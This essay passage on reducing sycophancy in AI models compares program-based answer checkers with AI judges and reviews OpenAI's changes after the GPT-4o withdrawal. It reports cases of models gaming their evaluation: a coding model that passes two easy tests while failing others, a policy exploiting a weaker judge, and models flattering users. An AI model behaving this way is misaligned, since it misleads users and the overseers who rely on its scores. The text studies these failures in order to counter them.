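When a program can check an answer, the developer can reward correctness instead of a rater's approval. A wrong answer then earns no reward, however well the model explains it. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the answer checker led to higher accuracy than the AI judge, with or without a critic.

But a checker rewards only what it tests. Wen and colleagues' programming model learned to pass two easy tests while failing many others. A mathematics checker that looks only at the final number will also reward a lucky guess or a faulty proof. Removing the judge's errors also doesn't guarantee that the model will learn something general. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, reward fell more between training problems and new ones for the model trained with the checker than for the models trained with an AI judge.

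No program can check the answers to most requests where flattery is tempting, such as whether someone should leave their job or forgive their brother. Elasky and colleagues point out that models have made less progress in areas like creative writing and experiment design, where developers still depend on human experts or AI ratings.

AI feedback can cover these requests. Developers can give the AI judge a written principle to prefer an honest correction to a flattering reply, and the judge can apply it thousands of times without getting tired or offended. Shapira and colleagues say their results support this approach, because sycophancy comes from human preferences that more human ratings would reproduce.

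But AI judges can be even more susceptible than people. In the test by Bharadwaj and colleagues, commercial language models chose the flattering answer far more often than people did. Zheng and others, cited by Elasky and colleagues, found that AI judges can also favour long answers, answers in a certain position, and their own writing. To counter the position and length biases, Khan and colleagues judged every debate twice, with the debaters in the opposite order the second time, and set strict word limits.

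A written principle such as "Correct the user's mistakes" doesn't give the judge any new knowledge, so it helps only if the judge can already recognise a mistake. Kenton and colleagues found that the policy exploited a weaker judge sooner, although letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this. A company that uses last year's model to judge this year's would face the same difficulty on questions that only the new model can answer.

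### What OpenAI says it is changing

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI said that, besides adding the launch tests described earlier, it was revising its training and the model's standing instructions to steer it away from sycophancy. It also planned to let users choose between several default personalities and give feedback during a conversation, and it was looking for ways to gather "broader, democratic feedback" on how ChatGPT should behave. The announcement describes what OpenAI intended to do and includes no measurements of whether the changes worked.

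Letting users choose a model's personality makes sense for differences in taste, such as whether they want jokes or a short answer. But it also lets someone who enjoys flattery choose the most flattering option. OpenAI's later trouble with goblins began with the reward for one of the personalities users could choose.

Feedback from a wider range of people would help if the current raters are unrepresentative, for example because frequent users click the rating buttons more often. It wouldn't help with a preference that nearly everyone shares, such as liking to be told they were right in an argument.

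OpenAI's plan to give long-term satisfaction much more weight addresses a more serious problem, since it could penalise advice that people later regret. But someone who never discovers a mistake may be just as satisfied a year later, as the ratings from Claude's users suggest.
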